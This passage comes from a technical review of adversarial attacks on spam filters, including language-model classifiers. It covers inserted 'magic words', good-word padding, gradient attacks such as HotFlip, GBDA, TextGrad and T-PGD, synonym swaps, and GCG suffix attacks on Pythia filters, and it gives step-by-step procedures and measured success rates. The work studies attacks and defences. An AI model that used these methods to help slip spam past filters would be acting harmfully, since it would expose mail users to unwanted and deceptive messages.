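| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 16.9% | 32.7% | 22.4% |
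| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% | 20.4% | 12.2% |
| End | 5.4% | 2.8% | 10.2% | 4.1% |

Tang and Li had expected language models to resist a list of unconnected words better than they resist coherent sentences, so they also wrote the magic words into sentences. These sentences got 38% to 52% of spam through when placed after the email's first sentence, compared with 33% to 45% for the words alone. Both versions got all the spam through when placed at the beginning of the email.

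They attribute the effect of position to the way language models use early text to interpret what follows. A simpler explanation is that both filters process only the first 32 tokens of each message. The tokenizers probably split most of the Enron names into several pieces, so 11 names at the beginning would fill most or all of that space, as would the 23 LingSpam words. The filter would then be classifying the inserted text, with little or none of the original spam. Words at the end of a long email fall outside the 32 tokens, so they can't affect the classification.

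A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by inserting ordinary text of the same length without magic words. Tang and Li report no such control. Their results therefore show that spammers can get past these filters by putting other text before the spam, but not that the words PGD found fool GPT-2 or BERT better than ordinary text would.

The small increases in missed spam with a magic sentence at the end of the email are also hard to interpret. On Enron, BERT after one round of training missed 2.1% of spam under this attack, less than the 3.5% it missed without one. On LingSpam, the rates under attack fit a test set of 97 or 98 spam messages, but BERT's 1.9% without an attack would instead fit one miss in 53, so the rates with and without an attack may come from different sets of messages.

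### Good words without gradients

Spammers were adding ham words to their messages long before anyone ran PGD on a spam filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words they would need. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled: a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression. Naive Bayes treats words as independent once the class is known. Its score is therefore also a weighted sum, in which each word's weight is

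log [P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | ham)]

A word that is more common in ham than in spam has a negative weight. To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through.

The strongest ham word had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. A spammer who knew every weight would therefore need to add at least eight words against naive Bayes, but might need only two against maximum entropy. Yet the maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam when both filters wrongly blocked 10% of ham.

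Lowd and Meek first considered spammers with no access to the filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Common English words worked, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get the median message through. Words that were common in English and relatively rare in spam were much better. With the best source of words for each filter, the spammer needed 112 against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. (Lowd and Meek extrapolated these numbers from typical word weights.)

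A spammer who can send test messages and see the verdicts can do better, even without the weights:

1. Start with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks.
2. Turn the accepted message into the blocked one, a word at a time, until the verdict changes. The last version is only just spam.
3. Add each candidate word to that version separately. If the filter now accepts it, the word is evidence of ham.

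A longer version of the procedure also finds the strongest ham words, by testing whether each can outweigh various spam words. Lowd and Meek found that 30 words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. On filters of this type, the attack uses the same heavily weighted words as L2 PGD, and the attacker needs only an account on the mail service.

In *Marginal Attacks of Generating Adversarial Examples for Spam Filtering*, Gu, Xie and colleagues (2021) chose "sensitive" words and added them to the end of a sentence. Adding a single word reduced a naive Bayes filter's accuracy from 93.6% to 55.8%. If the word never corrected an existing mistake, it made the filter misclassify about 40% of the messages it had previously classified correctly. The number of those that were spam can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

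The effect is much larger than the weights of Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter would suggest. That filter's strongest word moved the median spam message only 13% of the way to being classified as legitimate. Gu and colleagues may have used shorter texts, where one word has less evidence to outweigh. Their altered messages also reduced a decision tree's accuracy from 100% to 1.51%. A tree tests features one after another, so a word tested near the top can send a message down a different branch regardless of the rest of its content.

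Repeating a good word helps a spammer only if the filter counts repeats. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) contrasts SpamBayes and DSPAM, which ignore repeats within a message, with POPFile, which counts them. If a filter adds a word's weight each time the word appears, a word with a weight of −0.13 that appears eight times has the same effect as eight different words of that weight appearing once each.

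Developers can respond by retraining the filter on the padded spam, though the spammer can then look for new words. In Vakanski's example, retraining raises the weights of "cheap" and "mortgage" to 1.5 and 2.0 and weakens those of the two names to −0.5 each, so the padded message again scores 2.5. In Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests, frequent retraining was also effective, especially when they duplicated the most recent examples to give them more influence.

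### A filter with no good words

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, removed the good words from the filter by requiring every weight in a logistic regression to be zero or positive. After each training update, they reset any negative weight to zero. This is a projection like the one in PGD, but applied to the filter's weights.

Such a filter marks a message as spam when

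w · x ≥ |b|, with every weight in w at least 0 and b negative

An empty message is ham by default. If x records which words are present and no weight in w is negative, adding a word changes one entry of x from 0 to 1 and either raises the score w · x or leaves it unchanged. "Eugene" and "Oregon" would have a weight of zero, so adding them to "cheap mortgage" would not change the score. No list of added words can lower the score, including any that PGD might find.

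Fleshman and colleagues tested this on the TREC 2006 and 2007 corpora, using the presence or absence of the 10,000 most common words as features. Their attacker knew all the weights and added the words whose weights were most negative.

| Measure | 2006, ordinary | 2006, non-negative | 2007, ordinary | 2007, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added words that let all spam through | 7 | none | 4 | none |
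| Accuracy without an attack | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Spam caught without an attack | 99.3% | 82.0% | 99.9% | 94.0% |
| Share of flagged mail that is spam | 97.4% | 91.2% | 99.9% | 96.2% |

This protection reduces the filter's accuracy. On the 2006 corpus, the non-negative filter misses 18% of spam even without an attack. If the test sets had the same mix of spam and ham as the full corpora, it also blocks roughly 15% of ham in the 2006 corpus and 7% in the 2007 corpus. These errors follow from the design, since mentioning a colleague's name can't lower the spam score of a genuine email about a cheap mortgage. The developer could raise the threshold to block less ham, but the filter would then miss more spam.

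Fleshman and colleagues argue that the loss is acceptable because the ordinary filters fail completely under attack. They also suggest running an ordinary model most of the time and switching to the non-negative one when there are signs of an attack, though this would protect only against attacks that the system detects.

The guarantee doesn't cover spam that the sender rewrites, a case Fleshman and colleagues didn't study. If a spammer replaces "Viagra" with "vi@gra", a trick that Lowd and Meek describe, a filter that doesn't recognise the new spelling no longer adds the original word's positive weight, so the score falls. With non-negative weights, the spammer has to alter or remove the words that describe the offer, which takes more effort than appending a list of words.

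Fleshman and colleagues write that the same logic applies to features other than presence and absence, provided they are never negative. The logic holds for raw counts but not for TF-IDF values that depend on the length of the email. The 20-word message above got past the filter with padding that had zero weight, and a filter with only positive weights would be just as vulnerable to it.

A non-negative version of MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a file's raw bytes, had a related weakness. It had learned to treat the padding after the end of a file as slightly malicious. Appending content to a file displaced some of that padding, and 0.6% of the malicious files then evaded detection. Random bytes worked as well as those chosen by the attack. A spam filter that reads only the first 32 tokens has a similar weakness, because text inserted at the beginning pushes the spam past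 that limit. Constraining the sign of the weights doesn't prevent this, since the filter never processes the words that were pushed out.

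## Gradient attacks built to end in real text

A gradient on embeddings, unlike one on word counts, doesn't show a spammer which words to type, and rounding the altered vectors to real words often restores the original message or ruins it. Between 2018 and 2024 researchers published several attacks that still use the gradient but produce real text as part of the method. These attacks also need a substitute for the norm limit, because ε and ρ measure how far vectors move, while a reader sees only words. Some cap the number of edits or restrict the permitted replacements, and others penalise clumsy text or changes in meaning.

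Most of the tests used news articles and reviews, and the classifiers are older than those in current use, so the success rates below are not estimates for a 2026 spam filter.

### Scoring every swap with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, looked for the single replacement that would raise the loss most. Let x be the one-hot vector at some position, with a 1 for the current token a. Replacing a with b lowers the entry for a to 0 and raises the entry for b to 1, so to first order

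change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

In a filter with an embedding layer, the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is (e_b − e_a) · g, where e_a and e_b are the tokens' embedding vectors and g is the gradient at that position. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible swap. For a message of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, testing the swaps one at a time would take about three million forward passes.

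The table applies the formula to the two-word filter from the earlier sections, which gives "prize today" a logit of 1.5. It shows how much each swap changes the logit, so the attacker wants a large negative change.

| Replacement | In place of "prize" | In place of "today" |
|---|---|---|
| award | +0.80 | +0.30 |
| meeting | −5.50 | +0.05 |
| tomorrow | −1.80 | −0.24 |
| prize | | +0.30 |
| today | −1.00 | |

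The best swap gives "meeting today", which evades the filter but no longer contains an offer. To avoid such swaps, the word-level version of HotFlip permits a replacement only if the two words are the same part of speech and their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It also does not replace very common words. In this vocabulary, only "award" is close enough to "prize", and only "tomorrow" is close enough to "today". "Award" raises the logit and "tomorrow" lowers it only to 1.26, so no permitted text gets past the filter.

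These estimates are exact because the filter is a weighted sum. In a neural filter, the formula applies the same slope over the whole distance between two words, which is usually much longer than an FGSM step, so an estimate can be badly wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each swap and use a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts at every stage.

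HotFlip mainly targets classifiers that read characters, and it worked very well on them. In a test on a network trained on AG News, a set of news items in four topics, it could change at most 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence counted. With a 50% confidence threshold, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average. Crowd workers could still tell the topic, with a median accuracy of 87.5% on the original items and 85.7% on the altered ones.

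The word-level attack was much weaker. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with the restrictions above and one or two swaps, it produced only 41 successful examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Looser restrictions would raise that figure but preserve the meaning less well, as HotFlip's texts in the 2020 comparison showed.

### Probabilities in place of words

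HotFlip chooses one swap at a time. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), which changes all positions at once by giving each one a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The classifier takes a vector at each position, so the attack supplies the average of all token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the attack can follow its gradient. It also always lies between real token vectors, whereas an ordinary embedding-space attack can leave the region that the vocabulary occupies.

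A vector between real tokens isn't a real token. Suppose the attack gives the first position of "prize today" a 70% probability of "prize" and a 30% probability of "meeting". The averaged vector is (0.4, 0.45), the logit is −0.15, and the filter marks the mixture as ham. But the attacker has to send one text or the other. Sampling from these probabilities gives "prize today" 70% of the time, which the filter catches, and "meeting today" 30% of the time, which is useless to the attacker.

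GBDA reduces this gap by adding random noise to the scores before it converts them to weights:

weight of token j at position i = exp((Θᵢⱼ + nᵢⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + nᵢᵥ) / T)

Θ is the table of scores that the attack adjusts, n is noise from a Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one token, chosen at random on each draw according to the probabilities. The classifier then receives something close to a real text each time, but the weights still have a gradient.

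The original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and every other token with zero. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a score of 12 keeps the original token in about 84% of draws, and a score of 15 in about 99%. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how models respond very close to the original text and doesn't sample attacks, so it uses a score of 20, which raises the probability to 99.994%.

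GBDA has no fixed limit on edits. It minimises a sum of three terms:

margin loss + λ_lm × disfluency + λ_sim × (1 − similarity)

The margin loss falls to zero once a wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's by a set margin. Because the loss uses logits directly, its slope doesn't vanish when the filter is very confident, as the slope of −log p does. Disfluency is measured by how improbable the text is under a language model. The similarity score, BERTScore, matches each token in the original to its closest counterpart in the new text, using vectors that reflect the context. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the attacker draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels.

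On 1,000 AG News items, the attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. The original and altered texts had a cosine similarity of 0.82, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that converts sentences to vectors. Guo and colleagues reported that about 2% of the tokens changed when the classifier split the written text into tokens again. This had little effect on the attack's success, and the accuracy figures already account for it.

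Two texts can have a similarity of 0.82 and still differ greatly in content. In one example, the European Commission's accession talks with Turkey became talks between the "eurozone Union" and Barcelona. A spam message changed that much could advertise a product the spammer doesn't sell.

Guo and colleagues also attacked one model with texts made for another, an experiment more relevant to spammers. They adjusted the probabilities on a GPT-2 classifier, then tried up to 1,000 sampled texts on BERT, using only BERT's labels. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8%, with an average of 107 tries per item and a lower similarity of 0.69. A spammer can get such labels by sending test messages, as in Lowd and Meek's attack. But Guo and colleagues had trained the GPT-2 classifier for the same task, so a spammer would also need suitable labelled mail to train a similar one.

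GBDA only replaces tokens, so it can't by itself pad spam with ham words. An attacker could first append filler tokens and let GBDA replace only those, as suffix attacks do. A related method in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) relaxes the choice of word pieces in the same way, but penalises changes in a word's appearance and length. Those penalties suit disguised spellings better than a measure of similarity in meaning does.

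### PGD with a budget of edits

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, came closest to carrying PGD over to text. Their variables are a probability that the attack replaces each token and a probability for each candidate replacement. The budget k limits the number of replaced tokens. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Ask a masked language model, which predicts words from their context, for likely replacements at every position. Remove antonyms and word fragments, and leave very common words alone.
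2. Draw 20 real texts from the current probabilities, compute the gradient for each and average the results.
3. Take a step against the gradient of a loss that combines evasion and fluency.
4. Project the probabilities back into the permitted region.
5. After 20 rounds, draw 20 texts and keep the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, restart, up to ten times.

The projection subtracts the same amount from every replacement probability and clips the results to between 0 and 1, with the amount set so that the clipped probabilities add up to k. Suppose k = 1 and a step has produced 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.25 gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.05, and clipping raises the last to 0. The expected number of replacements is now one, but independent draws would still replace both of the first two tokens 23% of the time. Enforcing a strict limit therefore also requires checking each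 sampled text.

When Hou and colleagues stopped drawing real texts in step 2, the success rate fell by 6 to 14 points. This fits the "prize or meeting" example, which illustrates that a gradient at a mixture of words can be a poor guide to the words themselves.

They compared the attack with HotFlip, GBDA and others on SST-2, the two-class version of the film-review data, with BERT as the classifier. Most attacks could change up to 25% of the words. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower perplexity means more fluent text.

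| Attack | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 278 |
| TextFooler (synonyms, no gradient) | 82.8% | 431 |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 314 |
| Greedy search over TextGrad's candidates | 87.8% | 428 |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 266 |

The greedy search is the most useful comparison because it chooses from the same list of replacements as TextGrad. Following the gradient raises the success rate by about six points. The difference in perplexity is less informative because TextGrad uses GPT-2's perplexity to pick the most fluent of its successful texts, and the scores in the table come from a larger model in the same family.

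TextGrad's success rate rose from 31.6% when it could change 5% of the words to 56.8% at 10% and 88.7% at 20%. This is the same kind of curve as success against ε, but a limit on the share of words changed is easier for a reader to interpret.

The penalties in GBDA are harder to compare across studies. On AG News with BERT, Hou and colleagues found that GBDA succeeded 70.3% of the time, while the figures from Guo and colleagues, who invented it, imply 97%. Hou and colleagues set the similarity weight λ_sim to 200, the top of the range that Guo and colleagues searched, because smaller values gave very poor texts on this dataset. The classifiers and test items may also have differed, but a penalty weight can evidently affect the success rate as much as a norm limit does.

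Hou and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training. Their results show that robustness to perturbed vectors can be a poor predictor of robustness to text. The table gives accuracy on SST-2, and none of the three models was trained against the BAE-R attack.

| Training | No attack | Under TextGrad | Under BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| PGD on embeddings | 92.3% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
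| TextGrad | 80.4% | 50.6% | 41.1% |

PGD on embeddings had no L2 limit in this experiment, so a small budget can't explain its weak effect. The HotFlip paper had reported a similar result with characters. Training on perturbed embeddings reduced HotFlip's success rate from 98.2% to 87.4%, while training on HotFlip's own altered texts reduced it to 69.3%. The gain from TextGrad training came with a drop of nearly 13 points in ordinary accuracy, which would be a large loss for a mail filter.

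### Decoding with a masked language model

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, returned to perturbing embeddings but replaced nearest-neighbour decoding with a language model. Their textual projected gradient descent (T-PGD) computes a perturbation over many steps and adds it at the embedding layer. The altered vectors then pass through the language model's layers, which amplify the change. The model's prediction head turns the result into text by scoring every token in the vocabulary for each position. The attacker still has to run that text through the classifier to see whether it evades detection.

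A small perturbation that rounding would undo may still change the model's prediction, because it may grow between the first layer and the last. The head also takes the surrounding words into account, as a trained decoder does.

T-PGD also works with gradients from a proxy model instead of the target. Yuan and colleagues report that it performs better overall than strong earlier attacks and produces more fluent and grammatical text. The T-PGD code uses the Universal Sentence Encoder in its metrics and lists a grammar checker among its packages.

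A fluent substitution can still change the meaning. "Cheap" and "expensive" both fit before "mortgage", and a masked language model is likely to rank both highly. TextGrad removes antonyms from its candidates to avoid such swaps. In spam, the attacker would also have to preserve the product name, the price and the link, and a general similarity score gives these no special weight.

Defenders can also use masked language models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, hide words in a text and have a masked language model fill them in. Attacked text tends to be unlike ordinary language, so filling in the gaps should change it differently from normal text. Their detector uses gradients to find words that matter little to the classifier and skips them, which saves much of the computation. T-PGD generates its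 texts with a masked language model, so they may be harder to detect this way than crude substitutions.

### Regenerating the message from a latent vector

Sooksatra and colleagues tested their encoder and decoder, described earlier, on AG News. The attack ran in these steps:

1. Encode the news item as a single vector v, the latent vector.
2. Decode v without any change and check that the classifier still gives the reconstruction the original topic.
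3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to v.
4. Change v to v + 0.05 × sign(gradient) and decode it again.
5. Count a success if the classifier gives the new text a different topic.

Step 3 is harder than it looks because the classifier takes tokens as input, and the decoder's choice of a token has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The gradient can't pass back through that choice without some approximation. Sooksatra and colleagues write down the gradient but don't explain how they computed it.

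The target was an LSTM with 90% accuracy on the test set. For each original topic, the success rate below is the sum of the figures listed for the wrong topics.

| Original topic | Success rate | Most frequent wrong topic |
|---|---|---|
| World | 15.2% | Business and Sci/Tech, 6.4% each |
| Business | 25.4% | Sci/Tech, 14.9% |
| Sport | 28.4% | World, 27.7% |
| Sci/Tech | 33.0% | Business, 18.2% |

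This method keeps the L-infinity limit of 0.05 but applies it to the latent vector, so it does not directly limit changes to the words. The reconstructions had already changed the stories before the attack began. A report on American cyclists' Olympic medals became an item on Indian cricket, and one about a massacre in Burundi became one about a clash in Gaza. Both kept their topic, which is all step 2 requires.

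Sooksatra and colleagues report success rates but no similarity score. They judged the results by printed examples, some of which mix the vocabulary of two topics, so the "correct" topic is doubtful. A reconstruction that keeps only the class would be useless to a spammer, because an advertisement for one product could become an advertisement for another and still count as spam.

*SPARTA* (2025) also searches the latent space of a text autoencoder, a model trained to encode and reproduce text. But its attack is black-box and targets systems that mark objects in a picture according to a written instruction, so its results don't carry over to text classifiers.

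### Synonym swaps on a spam filter

Ebrahimi, Guo, Hou, Sooksatra and their colleagues tested their attacks on news, reviews and other general text, not spam. The closest attack on spam is AG-WEP, the gradient-guided synonym attack mentioned earlier, which *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* credits to Gregory and Liao (2023). The phishing paper describes the attack only briefly and does not name the corpus or mention a test of whether the messages kept their meaning.

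Kuleshov and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, report a fuller experiment on spam, but their attack uses no gradients. They change one word at a time by a greedy search:

1. For each word in the message, take its 15 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together.
2. Score the message with each permitted replacement.
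3. Keep the replacement that moves the classifier's score furthest toward the wrong label.
4. Repeat until the wrong label's score reaches 0.7 or the search has replaced half the words.

For a 100-word message, each round of the greedy search can require 1,500 scores. HotFlip would estimate them all from one backward pass, but the greedy search works without access to the weights and measures each change's effect exactly. It still requires a numerical score, which a spammer who sees only whether a message lands in the spam folder doesn't have.

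Two further limits take the place of a norm bound. The average of the message's word vectors may move by at most 0.2 in L2, and a language model must assign the new text about the same probability as the old. The first limit becomes looser as messages get longer, because one swap in a 100-word message moves the average by only a hundredth of the distance between the two words' vectors. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the second limit for spam because so much spam is already malformed.

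They tested the attack on the TREC 2007 corpus, using the message text without headers. They list three figures for spam under four model names. The printed spam examples involve only the three models below, so the figures presumably belong to those models.

| Accuracy | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word-level convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.1% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Random synonyms | 97.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% |
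| Chosen synonyms | 15.1% | 39.8% | 64.5% |

If messages that were misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the success rates are about 84%, 60% and 35%. Random synonyms had almost no effect, so the attack worked because of the words it chose. The paper's abstract describes linear classifiers as less affected than neural networks, but these figures and the paper's discussion indicate the opposite. In naive Bayes, two synonyms can have quite different weights because one happened to be more common in the training spam.

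The accuracies aren't broken down by spam and ham, so the share of spam that would evade the filter is very uncertain. If the attacked messages had the corpus's two-to-one mix, the convolutional network's 35-point drop could mean that anywhere from about 3% to 53% of spam got through, depending on how many of the errors were ham newly marked as spam. The printed examples all start as spam, but the table may also include ham.

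Kuleshov and colleagues also asked crowd workers to classify 100 messages before and after the attack on the LSTM. The workers labelled 87% of the originals correctly and 93% of the altered versions, and they rated the writing about equally, at 2.64 and 2.75 out of 5. People could evidently still recognise which messages were spam, but the altered spam might no longer sell anything. In one example, the attack changed "your loan application is waiting dear homeowner" to "your borrower apps is hoping pricey landowner", and the convolutional network's spam score fell from 89% to 0%. The attack also replaced "http" in the message's link with "myspace".

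## Spam classifiers of different sizes under a gradient-guided suffix attack

Synonym swaps often spoil a spammer's offer because they rewrite the message. A spammer can avoid this by only adding text, as in the good-word attacks on older filters. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues used gradients to choose the added text and tested the attack on spam filters of very different sizes. The final version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (5 June 2025), adds a second family of models.

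The main experiments use Pythia, a family of language models with similar architectures and the same training text. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a class, then trained the models on Enron-Spam for three passes. The filters have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and each labelled more than 85% of unaltered emails correctly.

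A filter's input consists of an instruction, the email and the word "Answer:". The attack inserts ten tokens between the email and "Answer:". Its success rate counts errors in both directions, so it can include ham that the suffix causes the filter to label as spam.

### A limit on added tokens

Suppose the two-word filter from the earlier sections has a third position, normally blank, where the embedding has weights (1, −0.5). "Prize today" still has a logit of 1.5, and the attacker may add one word.

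| Added word | Logit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| award | 2.9 | spam |
| prize | 2.5 | spam |
| today | 2.0 | spam |
| tomorrow | 1.6 | spam |
| meeting | −0.25 | ham |

"Prize today meeting" gets past the filter with the offer intact. If the blank counts as (0, 0), the third vector has moved by 1.5 in L-infinity and 1.8 in L2, while the first two haven't moved. An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.5 couldn't move the third vector that far, but it could shift "prize" and "today" slightly, which the suffix attack can't do. Since each attack can make changes that the other can't, no formula like ρ = ε√n converts one limit into the other.

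An added token may have any embedding in the vocabulary, however far that is from the blank it replaces, but it can't have a vector between two real tokens. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes. The attacker can't try them all, but each one consists of real tokens, so the attack needs no rounding. (A spammer would still have to check that the filter splits the written suffix into the same tokens.)

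The ten-token limit also stays the same for emails of any length. Ten added tokens make up 9% of the altered text if the original has 100 tokens, but 2% if it has 500.

Howe and colleagues assume that the suffix doesn't change the correct label, and they checked a random sample of altered texts by hand. This assumption is safer for added text than for replaced words, because spam with a few odd tokens at the end is still spam. The suffixes are usually gibberish; one added to a film review begins "gaveits Always 7 proportion". The cleaning step in Hotoğlu and colleagues' email filter would remove the digit and might change the other tokens, so an attack on that filter would have to account for this step.

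### Choosing the tokens with and without gradients

The gradient attack is called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It works as follows:

1. Start with ten arbitrary tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the ten positions and use it to estimate the effect of every possible swap, as HotFlip does. List the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
3. Draw 128 single-token swaps at random from these lists and run the filter on each resulting text.
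4. Keep the best text and return to step 2.

HotFlip's estimates can be badly wrong, so GCG uses them only to shortlist candidates, then measures the real effect of those it samples from the shortlist.

To find out how much this search helps, Howe and colleagues compared it with a baseline called RandomToken. It replaces all ten tokens with random ones, checks the filter's output, and repeats until the filter misclassifies the text or the attempts run out. In the comparison by model size, they ran GCG for ten iterations on spam and allowed RandomToken up to 1,280 attempts. Ten iterations of GCG also test 10 × 128 = 1,280 texts. By the paper's formulas, computing the gradients adds about 2% to the compute needed to run those texts, so the two attacks were allowed nearly the same amount of compute.

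Any advantage GCG has at these settings therefore comes from a better search, but the gradient may not account for all of it. GCG also builds on its best suffix so far, while RandomToken starts again each time. Testing a third attack that kept the best suffix but proposed random swaps would separate the two effects.

RandomToken is also a black-box attack, since it needs only the filter's verdicts. Gleave (2024), a co-author of the paper, describes it in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* as surprisingly effective against some models. An ordinary spammer could run it by sending test messages, although a mail service might notice more than a thousand near-identical messages.

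### Are larger filters harder to fool?

The smallest filters were the easiest to fool, but above about 100 million parameters, larger filters were not consistently more robust. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the project, found that spam filters above that size were markedly more robust than smaller ones. Robustness levelled off between about 100 million and 1 billion parameters and seemed to improve again beyond that. The later paper included larger models, and the attack succeeded more often against the filter with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 123.7 million.

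The trend was much clearer on IMDB film reviews, where GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to less than 20% on the largest. For spam, Gleave roughly estimated in a spoken remark that the rate fell from 90% to 10% over the whole range of sizes, though it could still have risen in the middle of the range. Gleave also called the overall relationship between size and vulnerability "a mess". Even if the estimate is right, a developer relying on size alone would need a model about a thousand times larger to get this protection.

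Part of the noise comes from chance in training. Howe and colleagues took copies of each Pythia model saved during the last 3% of its original training and turned each copy into a classifier. Copies of the same model differed widely in robustness, and these chance effects could outweigh a doubling of model size, or sometimes a tenfold increase. They attribute this to training settling on any of many solutions that do about equally well on ordinary text, only some of which also resist attack. A developer who trains one large filter and one small one could easily find the small one more robust.

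The number of iterations also matters. Howe and colleagues varied it by task because more iterations raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The ten-iteration results therefore don't estimate worst-case robustness, and they would fail Carlini and colleagues' check that doubling the iterations makes little difference. An untrained filter's advantage at ten iterations mainly shows that a working suffix takes longer to find, though one seems to exist for nearly every email.

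### What more attack compute buys

Success rates rose much more regularly with the attacker's compute than they fell with model size. Let s be the success rate and C the compute the attacker spends. Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) = a · log₁₀(C) + b

The odds of success are therefore proportional to C raised to the power a. If a is 0.5, four times the compute doubles the odds, which raises a 20% success rate to 33%, or a 90% success rate to 95%. If a is 0.25, the attacker needs 16 times the compute to double the odds.

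Under GCG, larger spam filters tended to have a smaller slope a, so extra compute helped the attacker less. The 2025 version found the same on spam with Qwen2.5, a newer family of language models that starts at 0.5 billion parameters. But under BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix by beam search, the slope on spam grew with model size in both families. The finding that extra compute helps less against larger filters may therefore depend on the attack.

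Howe and colleagues express the attacker's compute as a share of the compute used to pretrain the model on general text. They estimate that a model with N parameters uses 2N operations per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass. Pythia's pretraining used 300 billion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10¹² × N operations. On a 500-token input, one GCG iteration with 128 candidates uses about 131,000 × N operations. Both totals are proportional to N, so ten iterations use about 0.00007% of the pretraining compute at every model size.

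In absolute terms, those ten iterations need about 10¹³ operations on the smallest filter and 1.5 × 10¹⁶ on the largest. On hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, they take 0.1 seconds on the smallest and 2.5 minutes on the largest. A relative measure makes sense if larger models are also more valuable to attack, as Howe and colleagues assume. For a spammer, the value of getting a message through depends on who reads it, not on the size of the filter, so the absolute amount of compute is more relevant.

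### Training on attacked emails

Adversarial training protected the filters far more than increasing their size did. Each round of the procedure in the 2025 version attacks emails from the training set and adds 200 altered ones, correctly labeled, to a growing pool. The filter then trains on 1,000 emails drawn from this pool and from 20,000 unaltered emails.

| Round | Attacked emails in the pool | Attacked emails used | Unaltered emails used |
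|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

From the fifth round on, the pool is larger than the 800 places available, and the procedure favours recent examples and those with a high loss.

Howe and colleagues reported results for spam filters of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters under 12 iterations of GCG. Before adversarial training, the attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of them, and more than 75% of the time against the three smallest. After five rounds, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every filter, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest. (With the 500 test emails used in the 2025 version, 1% is about five emails.)

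The training schedule may partly explain why larger filters appear to learn more from the same number of examples. The procedure raises the attack from 8 iterations to 64 over the course of training, which lasts 5 rounds for the largest Pythia model and 60 for the smallest. By the fifth round, the largest would be training against 64 iterations and the smallest against only about 13. If the 2024 results used the same schedule, the larger filters had been trained against a much stronger attack.

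The filters kept or improved their accuracy on unaltered text, unlike the sentiment classifier trained on TextGrad's altered reviews. A suffix may be easier to learn to resist because it leaves all the original words in place, so the filter can classify the email correctly by learning to ignore a few odd tokens.

### Stronger attacks and other positions

A filter that learned only to ignore an email's last ten tokens would be easy to evade, since the spammer could put the attack text a little earlier. Howe and colleagues tested for this by inserting the ten tokens 90% of the way through the email, which would leave about 50 ordinary tokens after them in a 500-token email. As training on suffixes continued, the larger filters kept improving against this attack, but the smallest Pythia filter stopped improving partway through. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 filter gained protection, as did Pythia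 filters of a similar size.

The prefix tests in the 2025 version used film reviews and chatbot replies, not email, so they don't show how well prefixes work against spam filters. This gap matters because Tang and Li's magic words worked best at the beginning, at least on filters that read only the first 32 tokens.

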